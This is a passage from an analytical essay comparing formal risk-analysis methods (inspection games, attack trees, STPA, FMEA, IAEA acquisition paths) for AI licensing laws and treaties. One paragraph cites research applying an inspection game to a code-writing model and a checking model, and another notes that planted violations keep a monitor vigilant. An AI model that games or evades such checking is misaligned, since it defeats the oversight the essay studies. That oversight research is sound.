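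Defenders of the four methods can argue that their lists are useful even without probabilities, because a worksheet or a tree sets out much of what an evader could do. The treaty's minimal cut sets remain correct whatever a state intends, because they follow from how the safeguards fit together. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* rejected the bioterrorism assessment but praised DHS for setting out the steps of an attack. A later chapter adds that event trees can help to focus attention where uncertainty is high or where a new defence could do most good.

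The reply is sound but incomplete, because an evader has every reason to look for routes that the lists omit. The treaty's tree, for example, at first omitted chips rented abroad. The same chapter recommends red teaming, in which people play the adversary, as a fairly cheap way to find what the analysts have overlooked. It adds that red teaming exposes weaknesses but doesn't determine which of them to spend money on.

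Analysts can make a list of failure modes much more useful by adding a column for who gains if the failure occurs. For many rows in the licensing worksheet, nobody gains, and ordinary error rates are good enough. But someone does gain from some failures that look innocent. A late review is usually caused by staffing problems, but if the law lets a developer release a model once the review deadline passes, the developer gains by sending thousands of pages in the last week.

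If somebody does gain, the analyst next records what that party would do if the government closed the route. The answer is often another row in the same table, and the two rows then need a joint remedy. To put a number on such a group of rows, it is safer to use the evader's chance of success on the best remaining route (0.4 after the crackdown in the example) than an average that includes routes a determined evader would not take.

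## Methods that model the adversary's choice

Analysts can roughly allow for adaptation by assuming that an evader takes the best remaining route. Several methods go further by predicting a strategic actor's choices from what it wants and knows. Analysts using them must guess at motives and beliefs instead of how often something happens, which is not always easier.

### The inspection game

A licensing agency has to decide how often to inspect. Suppose a developer licensed by agency (b) gains 4 from a breach if nobody detects it and loses 16 if the agency does. An inspection costs the agency 1 and prevents a harm of 20 if there is a breach.

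| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, agency −1 | Developer 0, agency 0 |
| Developer breaches | Developer −16, agency −1 | Developer 4, agency −20 |

Neither side has a fixed plan it can stick to. If the agency always inspected, the developer would comply and the agency would be paying for nothing. If the agency then stopped, the developer would breach. Game theorists look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In this game, both sides have to act at random. The agency inspects with a probability q that makes the developer's expected gain from a breach, 4(1 − q), equal to its expected loss, 16q. The developer breaches with a probability p that makes the expected harm without an inspection, 20p, equal to the inspection's cost of 1. Writing g for the developer's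 gain, b for its loss, c for the cost of inspecting and L for the harm,

q = g/(g + b) = 4/20 = 0.2, and p = c/L = 1/20 = 0.05.

If a legislature doubled the penalty to 32, the breach rate p would stay at 0.05, because the penalty does not appear in the formula for p. The inspection rate q would fall to 4/36, or about 0.11, because the heavier penalty makes a breach less tempting and the agency can save money by inspecting less until the temptation returns. Undetected breaches would rise slightly, from 4% to 4.4% of cases. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the breach rate.

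In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) coined the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a strategic opponent like the weather. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can rely on the probability of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed is playing against police who also make decisions. Tsebelis showed that in games like this one, changing one player's payoffs changes the other player's equilibrium strategy but not the first player's.

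*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders also responded to it more than predicted. The paper itself applies the game to two language models, one that writes code and one that checks it. It finds that the equilibrium need not be stable, so the two sides may keep circling it without settling. Adjusting the rewards as the models learned cut confident wrong answers on programming tests by as much as 52%, though a legislature could hardly change its penalties that often.

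The game's other assumptions are also doubtful for AI. A developer deals with the same agency every year, so it could lose future licences as well as pay a fine for a breach. The gain from a breach can also change. If a rival is about to release a better model, the gain might rise from 4 to 9, and the agency would have to inspect 36% of the time to deter a breach. The agency may not learn of the change until it is too late.

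Perfect inspection is the least realistic assumption. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches they look for, the agency has to inspect 40% of the time, and the breach rate doubles to 10%. If they catch a tenth, as the airport screeners and the Gujarat auditors roughly did, the developer will breach even if the agency inspects every time. The paradox then disappears, because the agency has no spare inspections to cut. Raising the penalty above 36 would make a breach unprofitable under constant inspection.

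*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to India's data-protection rules. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is therefore 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three. The paper recommends improving detection, or choosing the controls more carefully, over hiring more auditors. But perfect detection would raise the yearly chance only to 40%, while checking 16 controls would raise it to 64%. The advice depends on automated checks being much cheaper than auditors.

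### Making the agency keep inspecting

The paradox of penalties also depends on the agency's freedom to inspect less. If the law fixed the inspection rate slightly above 20%, the developer in the example would comply. The agency would then spend about 0.2 per case on inspections, whereas in the equilibrium it loses an average of 1 from inspections and harm together. Doubling the penalty would then help, because a fixed rate just above 11% would be enough to make the developer comply.

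This is probably the most useful result in the literature for licensing. The agency already has the legal power to inspect, and the legislature can set a minimum inspection rate in the same law as the penalty. Keeping to that rate is the difficult part, because a successful agency would find almost no violations, and a finance ministry might reasonably ask why it was still paying for inspections.

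Another option is to change what the agency gains. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models a game between users, developers and regulators, in which a regulator can be lenient and the government rewards it for catching a developer that broke the rules. In the example above, a reward of 5 for each breach caught would lower the breach rate from 5% to 4%, since the agency would value catching one at 25 instead of 20. But an agency that depended on such rewards would have some interest in breaches continuing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which models audits of whether a company has removed people's data from an AI model, also counts the expected fines as a benefit to the auditor.

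Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Bova and others that finds that incentives for vigilance decline in AI auditing markets. They also cite a proof by Rahman that planted violations can keep a monitor honest. Using a referee to measure how often treaty inspectors miss violations, as suggested earlier, would therefore also give the inspectors a reason to keep looking.

### Probabilities on the opponent's reasoning

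Game theory usually assumes that each side knows what the other wants. *Governing AI Forgetting*, for example, assumes that the auditor knows the relevant characteristics of the company's model and how much data the company has to remove. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls such assumptions strict and unrealistic, and points out that a game with several equilibria doesn't give a unique prediction.

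Their alternative is adversarial risk analysis, which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks built from statistical risk analysis and game theory in *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2009). As Banks, Gallego and colleagues explain in *Adversarial risk analysis* (2022), the analyst states beliefs about the opponent's aims, abilities, expectations and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from the opponent's side, rather than directly assigning a probability to what the opponent will do. Because those beliefs are uncertain, the result is a probability for each act the opponent might choose.

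Suppose the agency knows only that the same developer's gain from a breach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The agency also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the developer will breach regardless of the inspection risk. Otherwise, the developer knows the inspection rate and breaches if it expects a net gain.

| Policy | Gain above which a breach pays | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
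| Inspect 20% of the time, penalty 16 | 4 | 70% |
| Inspect 33% of the time, penalty 16 | 8 | 40% |
| Inspect 20% of the time, penalty 32 | 8 | 40% |

In the first row, a careful developer breaches with probability 0.6, so the total is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. The heavier penalty works here because the agency commits to an inspection rate before the developer decides. No policy in this range can bring the risk below 25%, because the reckless developer doesn't respond to inspections or penalties in this range. To get below that, the agency would need a safeguard that works without the developer's cooperation, such as cloud companies' records.

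The agency recalculates the developer's choice for each policy instead of relying on a fixed 70%, while its beliefs about the gain can stay the same. This answers the main complaint about the American bioterrorism assessment. But the range from 0 to 10 and the one chance in four are still guesses. The analysis also becomes harder if the developer is trying to predict the agency, because the agency must then estimate what the developer expects the agency to do, and so on. Analysts have to stop that chain somewhere, and where they stop can change the answer.

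### Deception in the control structure

Knowing how often to inspect is of little use if the developer can falsify what the inspectors see. STPA-Sec, William Young and Nancy Leveson's security version of STPA, is better suited to that problem. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson counts both intentional and accidental losses and defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way. An STPA-Sec analysis starts with the losses to avoid rather than a list of likely attackers. The method is mostly the same as ordinary STPA, but in the fourth step the analyst also considers how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action.

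One unsafe control action in the earlier analysis was restoring a suspended licence too soon. An analyst using ordinary STPA might trace it to an evaluator who tested the wrong version of the model by mistake. An analyst using STPA-Sec would also consider deliberate causes. The developer might submit a repaired version for testing and then put the old one back into service, or an intruder might alter the evaluator's report on the agency's computers. The agency could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one taken from the model in use, and confirm the result with the evaluator through a separate channel. The fingerprint comparison would also catch the evaluator's mistake, so the agency wouldn't need to know whether to expect error or deception.

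This means STPA-Sec complements a fixed inspection rate for a licence well. Analysts do not have to specify payoffs, but without them the method cannot predict which attack a developer would try next. Like ordinary STPA, it also does little about a captured agency head. Guarding against that would require a second official to sign the head's decisions.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear research centre, have used systems-theoretic analysis to study safety, security and safeguards together, with an international shipment of spent nuclear fuel as their example. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections meant to keep nuclear material out of weapons. The three aims can conflict. For instance, giving emergency crews the route in advance helps after an accident, but more people could leak it to thieves. Treaty (c) has a similar conflict between verification and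 trade secrets.

### Attack trees for a threshold

Inspection games are less useful for a compute threshold, because deliberately staying below it is legal. The cost of avoiding the law is what matters, and an attack tree can show it.

An attack tree is a fault tree in which the top event is the attacker's goal and each OR gate represents the attacker's choice among routes. The security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised the method in 1999. Analysts can assign costs to the steps instead of probabilities. They add the costs under an AND gate and take the lowest cost under an OR gate, because the attacker can choose the cheapest route.

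Suppose a developer wants a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations but wants to avoid having to notify the agency. Suppose also that complying with the law would cost it $50 million. The avoidance costs below are invented.

| Route | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Train in stages, each below the line | 5 |
| Distil another company's model: collect its outputs (20) and disguise the accounts (10) | 30 |
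| Use far more compute at inference | 60 |
| Train abroad | 400 |

The developer would train in stages. If the legislature fixes the wording so that all stages count, the developer turns to distillation, which costs $30 million. If the law then covers distilled models effectively, the cheapest route left costs $60 million, which is more than complying. The legislature can stop there, at least for this developer, even though two routes remain open. It could also have stopped after fixing the wording if it had reduced the cost of complying to $25 million, for instance by shortening the forms.

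An FMEA worksheet has no such stopping rule. However, the tree's result is only as accurate as its cost estimates, and costs differ between developers. A company with a data centre abroad might pay $20 million for the last route instead of $400 million, so the analyst should work through the tree separately for each kind of developer. Costs also fall as methods improve.

### Acquisition paths for a treaty

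Nuclear inspection is the nearest precedent for mapping ways to evade a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. From the late 1980s, its inspectors worked from a standard list of activities for each type of declared facility. According to IAEA (2014), they came to focus more on completing the list than on what it was meant to achieve.

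The IAEA now also uses acquisition path analysis. For each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, analysts map every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a weapon, then set an objective for detecting each step. In one example, a state diverts uranium from a declared plant, makes it into targets at a secret site, irradiates them in a declared research reactor and secretly extracts the plutonium. Inspectors have four chances to discover this path, two of them at declared facilities.

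IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a revised procedure in which analysts estimate how long each path would take and sort the paths into three groups of up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more. Short paths and those that use the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. To make the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns the goals into a minimum frequency and intensity of inspection. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the procedure to 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell, so better targeting did not require many more inspectors.

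The official method does not judge whether a state intends to cheat, which matters diplomatically. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021) describes tense discussions between 2012 and 2014 over the IAEA's plan to assess each state as a whole. Rivals in an AI treaty would probably be at least as sensitive about being assessed, and could accept a map of technical routes more easily than a rating of their honesty.

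Listner, Canty and colleagues add the state's choice in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* (presented in 2014). They grade each step from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for difficulty, time and cost, and add up the average grades along each path. The higher the total, the less a successful path is worth to the state. In the model, the state chooses a path or complies, and the inspectorate chooses what to look for. A computer finds the equilibrium.

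Suppose the most attractive path is worth 1 to the state if it succeeds and −1 if it is detected, ignoring false alarms. Deterring the state from that path requires a detection chance above 50%. A path with twice the total grade is worth only 0.5 if it succeeds, so a detection chance above 33% is enough. Inspectors can therefore give less attention to the harder path, but if they ignored it, a state might choose it.

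The method is weakest where it matters most for AI, in estimating the chance of detecting undeclared facilities, which Listner and colleagues call an unsolved task. Their simplest suggestion is to assume that inspectors using every available measure would miss 10% of violations there, as at declared facilities, but they concede that this is almost impossible to validate. The treaty's fault tree has the same gap in its values for intelligence and whistleblowers. The IAEA's time bands also don't transfer to AI, because the shortest covers paths of up to two years, while the training run in the earlier example takes 58 days. The older goal of detecting within a month that a state has diverted material ready for use in a weapon is a closer guide.

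### Whether the states would keep the treaty

Mapping paths shows where to look, but not how much detection is enough to keep two rivals in an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates this with a game in which a leading state and a follower six months behind both pause AI development. Each state gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the other state detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. A breakout therefore stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches

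(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32.

In the treaty's fault tree, intelligence and whistleblowers expose a determined state with smuggled chips 70% of the time. With these payoffs, that would be more than enough to deter a breakout, if the exposure came in time. But at the 32% level, a state that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either state would pay for in the model.

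The time to respond also shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret programme needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after 18.9 months the required monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost.

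A more dangerous race can weaken the agreement, because it makes the threat to resume racing less credible. In a scenario where Gan gives a race an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by resuming the race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring is again too expensive.

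Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and leaves out the secrets that monitoring might expose. The ranking of the payoffs is also disputed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence may be a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to breaking out alone. If so, and if states act rationally, enforcement is unlikely to be necessary. In Gan's game, the 3.2 would drop below 2.5, and deterrence would require no detection. The states would still want some verification, because neither could be sure that the other saw the race the same way.

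*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a position between these, arguing that verification makes defection less valuable because a large lead becomes harder to build. If that lowered the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 2.8, the required chance of detection would fall from 32% to 17%. Two governments are unlikely to agree on such numbers, and neither would want to reveal its own. Each could use adversarial risk analysis privately to estimate the other's. But they could draw up the list of paths together, since they can agree that a path exists without agreeing on how tempting it is.

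## Does formal analysis find more than expert criticism?

A legislature that wants to know what is wrong with a draft AI law has a cheaper option than any of these methods. It can send the draft to a few experienced people and ask for their objections. A formal analysis is worth the extra work only if it adds to what they would say, and there are five ways to check whether it does:

- The analysts find real problems that the critics missed.
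- Two teams that analyse the same thing separately reach similar results.
- The ranking puts the most important problems near the top.
- Somebody makes a different decision because of the analysis.
- The benefit justifies the hours spent.

A long list of problems does not pass any of these tests by itself, because its entries may be trivial, repetitive or wrong. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the early 1990s and record what goes wrong.

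### Predicted and reported failures

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012), Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two teams at English teaching hospitals to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. A researcher who watched the work for two weeks saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The researchers then compared the teams' failure modes with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13. Of the nine they missed, seven were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident, and two involved giving the drug by the wrong route.

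A forgotten dose is not an obscure failure, and a nurse using no formal method might have thought of it. An analyst using STPA would have had to consider it, because "not given when needed" is one of the method's four forms of unsafe control action. A careful process FMEA also includes checking whether somebody might skip a step, so the fault may lie more in how the teams applied FMEA than in the method itself.

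The same study came close to testing the teams against outside critics. Of the 70 professionals Shebl and colleagues invited, 14 took part, and the researchers later sent the finished analysis to the other 56. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One was satisfied, one questioned the scoring scales, and the third named important failures that both teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies. One reader could therefore improve on the work of two teams, but only one of the 56 did so, and that reader had the teams' list to start from.

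*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports a similar success rate for an analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. The failure modes that the team identified covered 25 of the 38 incidents that staff reported over two years. Nine of the 13 that the team missed were delays or problems with appointment times, and one was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

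Incident reports are an imperfect test of a team's predictions because staff don't report everything, and a rare catastrophe the team foresaw may not happen within two or three years. Comparing predictions with reports can show that a team missed something, but not that its other predictions were wrong. This matters for AI because the failures that worry regulators most have not happened yet.

### Agreement and ranking

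The seven people on the British radiotherapy team first scored 34 failure modes separately, on scales from 1 to 10. For 17 of the 34, their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. They then met and agreed on a single set of scores. This is common practice, but anyone who reads only the final table won't see the disagreement. In *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists also scored the failures separately before the team settled the differences, and nobody formally recorded their size.

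Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording. In *Application of an updated severity-based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), physicists from several institutions gave more consistent scores after rewriting the failure modes as concrete scenarios. The worksheet for the compute threshold would benefit from the same rewriting. "Training happens in a third country" could mean a start-up renting a few chips or a leading developer moving all its staff, and the right severity score depends on which one the analyst imagines.

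Different teams may also disagree about what matters most. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two institutions that used the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment. Only six failure modes appeared in both institutions' top 20. Different professions agreed somewhat more, with nine or ten in common. The study attributes the gap between institutions mainly to differences in how they work, so both lists could be right. That explanation would not apply to two teams analysing the same draft law.

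The ranking also depends on the formula. When Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked failures by risk priority number, coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily came first, with a score of 400. Treating the wrong patient scored only 40 and did not make the top ten, although the team had given it the maximum severity. When they ranked by severity first, it rose to joint third. The formula mattered less in the exercise with rewritten scenarios, where the risk priority number and the newer priority table picked the same seven leading failures, partly because both used the same scores.

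### Hours and decisions

Gilmore and Rowbottom's British analysis took 29.5 staff-hours, compared with 75 and 258 hours for others they cite. The 258-hour analysis covered 409 failure modes. Theirs was quicker partly because one physicist drafted the list from earlier risk assessments and personal knowledge, and the rest of the team then removed two entries and added four. Much of the result was therefore one expert's criticism, put in a table and checked by colleagues.

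Staff can struggle to find even a few hours for a formal analysis. Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced the method in the children's department of a Finnish university hospital. Staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Lack of time prevented seven of the others. In three cases the person in charge thought the analysis unnecessary, and one unit could not find a suitable process to analyse.

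The eight completed analyses took about 100 staff-hours of meetings and produced 52 planned changes. One team decided to replace the glass bottles used for pasteurising breast milk, though safety reports had already drawn attention to the pasteurisation process. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the changes staff would have made anyway. Färlin-Helin and colleagues add that studies of FMEA seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards.

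A hundred hours of work is very little compared with the harm a badly designed AI law could do. But the work would fall on the few people who understand both AI and regulation, and an agency might need the same people to evaluate models.

### One formal method against another

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes automatically. The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22. Eleven of the STPA hazards matched 13 of the FMEA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broader. That left 11 hazards that only the STPA found and eight that only the FMEA found.

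Some of these differences seem to follow from the methods. Only the STPA analyst noticed that the car might brake for no reason, probably because STPA includes a prompt about commands given at the wrong time. None of STPA's standard prompts suggests that an attacker might impersonate a sensor, which only the FMEA analyst noticed. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results, although the STPA described causes in more detail. However, a different person carried out each analysis, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst, and two people using the same method might have disagreed just as much.

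The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If that analyst found half of all the hazards, and matching hazards count once, the total is about 38. Together, the two analysts found 30, so both would have missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because both analysts were likely to notice the obvious hazards.

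The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, tried fault trees, FMEA, STPA and other methods on a real nuclear reactor design. According to Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, only STPA found the scenario behind an accident that had happened at a plant of that design without the analysts knowing about it. Hiding a known accident from the analysts is an excellent test, but one accident is a small sample, and Teikari takes the result from a primer by Leveson and others who developed STPA. In another case he reviews, an engineer applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada and found more hazards than an earlier FMEA had, but none of the extra ones was particularly significant.

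According to Williams and Clark (2019) in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis in Nuclear Power*, EPRI's research led to the conclusion that no single method was enough for digital controls. Their laboratory, Sandia, responded by adding unsafe control actions from STPA to fault trees. In an invented example of a cooling system that fails only if both steam generators are lost, this raised the number of cut sets from 36 to 256.

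The increase from 36 to 256 cut sets may come from only 20 new events. The figures fit a tree with six hardware causes for each generator, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Adding ten control errors to each side gives 16 × 16 = 256. A more useful result was that eight of the system's 18 digital components could not contribute to this failure, so the plant could concentrate on protecting the other ten.

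Many favourable reports on STPA come from its developers, their students or people with a method of their own to promote. In 2014, Teikari listed the shortage of independent experience as a weakness. The comparison at NASA had the same problem, although it did compare STPA with specialists who mostly relied on interviews and discussion. Most of the other studies compare one formal method with another, which does not show whether either is better than a good critic.

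### What critics have found without these methods

Experts have written long criticisms of AI governance plans without using fault trees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates each for four risks: loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule. For one of them, an American government project to build superintelligence before anyone else, it lists seven failure modes, including losing the lead to China and an AI-assisted seizure of power.

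Any one of the seven failures would defeat the project, so an analyst could join them with an OR gate. This would show how demanding the plan is. If each failure had an independent 10% chance, the project would succeed only 48% of the time (0.9^7). But the analyst would still need knowledge of AI and international politics to identify the seven failures.

Barnett and Scher prefer an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. STPA's four forms offer a quick way to check how thoroughly they have criticised their own plan. They consider a halt that comes too late, one triggered by a false alarm, one that never happens for lack of political support, and one that collapses after a change of government. They seem to give the least attention to a halt that lasts longer than necessary, which they treat mainly as slowing the benefits of AI. STPA would add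 little to their list here, but it might make this drawback harder to pass over quickly.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that international governance failed because of the political economy of AI rather than a lack of foresight. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to restrict its industry by treaty, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights, and international bodies lack the power to enforce rules. Companies also far outspend regulators. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI safety institute, while the largest cloud companies' capital spending was expected to reach $527 billion in 2026 alone.

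If they are right, finding another loophole in a draft treaty will not bring the treaty closer to being signed. They think rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, and recommend preparing treaty texts and emergency powers in advance. Formal methods would be more useful for that preparation, for instance to check who could declare an emergency and what information those people would have.

Black (2014), in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, looked for common causes in five cases that had each been the subject of an independent inquiry:

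- the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River mine, which killed 29 people;
- the blowout of the Macondo oil well;
- the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England;
- the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland;
- the construction of thousands of leaky homes in New Zealand.

She identifies six kinds of cause, including poor incentives, muddled organisation and misplaced trust. By comparing cases, which none of the four methods does, she finds that weak leadership and a lack of expertise recur in very different industries.

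An analyst using a formal method could probably have reached part of most of these findings.

| Critics' finding | What an analyst could probably find | What the analyst would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Officials licensed the Pike River mine without checking safety (Black) | Nobody who issues licences has a duty to consider safety | Why the government allowed this |
| Two regulators at Buncefield had different priorities and often no clear lead (Black) | Each may wait for the other | That they would largely ignore their written agreement to cooperate |
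| Industry and Congress blocked safer rules for offshore drilling (Black) | The rules do not cover new techniques | Who gained from keeping the old rules |
| Britain's financial regulator held back because politicians wanted to protect the City of London (Black) | The regulator may intervene too late | The political pressure |
| AI regulators depend on what companies report (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Independent feedback is missing | Why governments don't pay for it |
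| Winning over decision makers is the hardest part of building an Off Switch (Barnett and Scher) | Nobody has the authority to order a worldwide halt | How to persuade them |

The middle column describes how a regime is arranged, and the last column mostly concerns what people want. An analyst could add motives to a diagram, but would have to learn them from someone who knows the politics.

Similarly, a control structure can show that an agency is allowed to order a halt, but not whether companies and the public would accept the order as legitimate. This matters because Wilkinson and colleagues found that officials can act quickly in a crisis if others accept their authority, but that the response fragments if others do not.

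The comparison is biased towards the critics in one respect, because Black wrote after the disasters and could draw on detailed inquiries. No one would have foreseen some of the causes. For example, the vapour cloud at Buncefield exploded with far greater pressure than experts expected, and investigators still could not fully explain why.

### What the extra work buys

Formal methods are most useful for coverage. Critics write about what interests them or what they know, which may be why distillation attracts more comment than licence renewal. A team filling in a worksheet has to consider renewal anyway. This advantage disappears if the team fills in the rows carelessly, as the omitted doses show.

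Formal methods also make an argument easier to check. Williams and Clark value being able to trace a path from a system's goals to a particular cause and back again. If a legislator disputes one assumption about the treaty, an analyst can change that branch and see which conclusions still hold. This is harder with an essay, where several conclusions may rest on an unstated assumption.

The strongest case for formal analysis is in finding duties that nobody holds. This takes more patience than brilliance, and anyone can check the result against the text of the law. It has found four actions in AI companies' public documents that are assigned to no one, and it would have exposed the gap in New Zealand's mining licences.

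However, a finished table can look complete when it is not. The hospital teams missed the most common failure, and the two analysts of the braking system probably missed several hazards. An agency could wrongly use such a table to dismiss later objections by arguing that the experts had already considered everything.

Scores can also make a guess look like a measurement. When a critic calls distillation the law's biggest weakness, readers know this is an opinion. A risk priority number looks more objective, although it may also be based only on opinion. Publishing the range of scores, not just the agreed one, would make this clear.

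None of these studies compared a group using a formal method with a similar group relying only on its expertise, and none tested either approach on a plan for governing AI. Such a test would be feasible. Researchers could plant 20 flaws in a draft AI law and randomly assign teams of four to use STPA or simply to criticise the draft, with eight hours for each team. If the number of flaws found typically varied by about three between teams, 16 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of three. That would take about 1,000 hours of participants' time. Because some problems, such as a lack of political will, are much harder to plant in a draft law than a missing duty, judges who did not know which teams had used STPA could also assess any other problems the teams raised.
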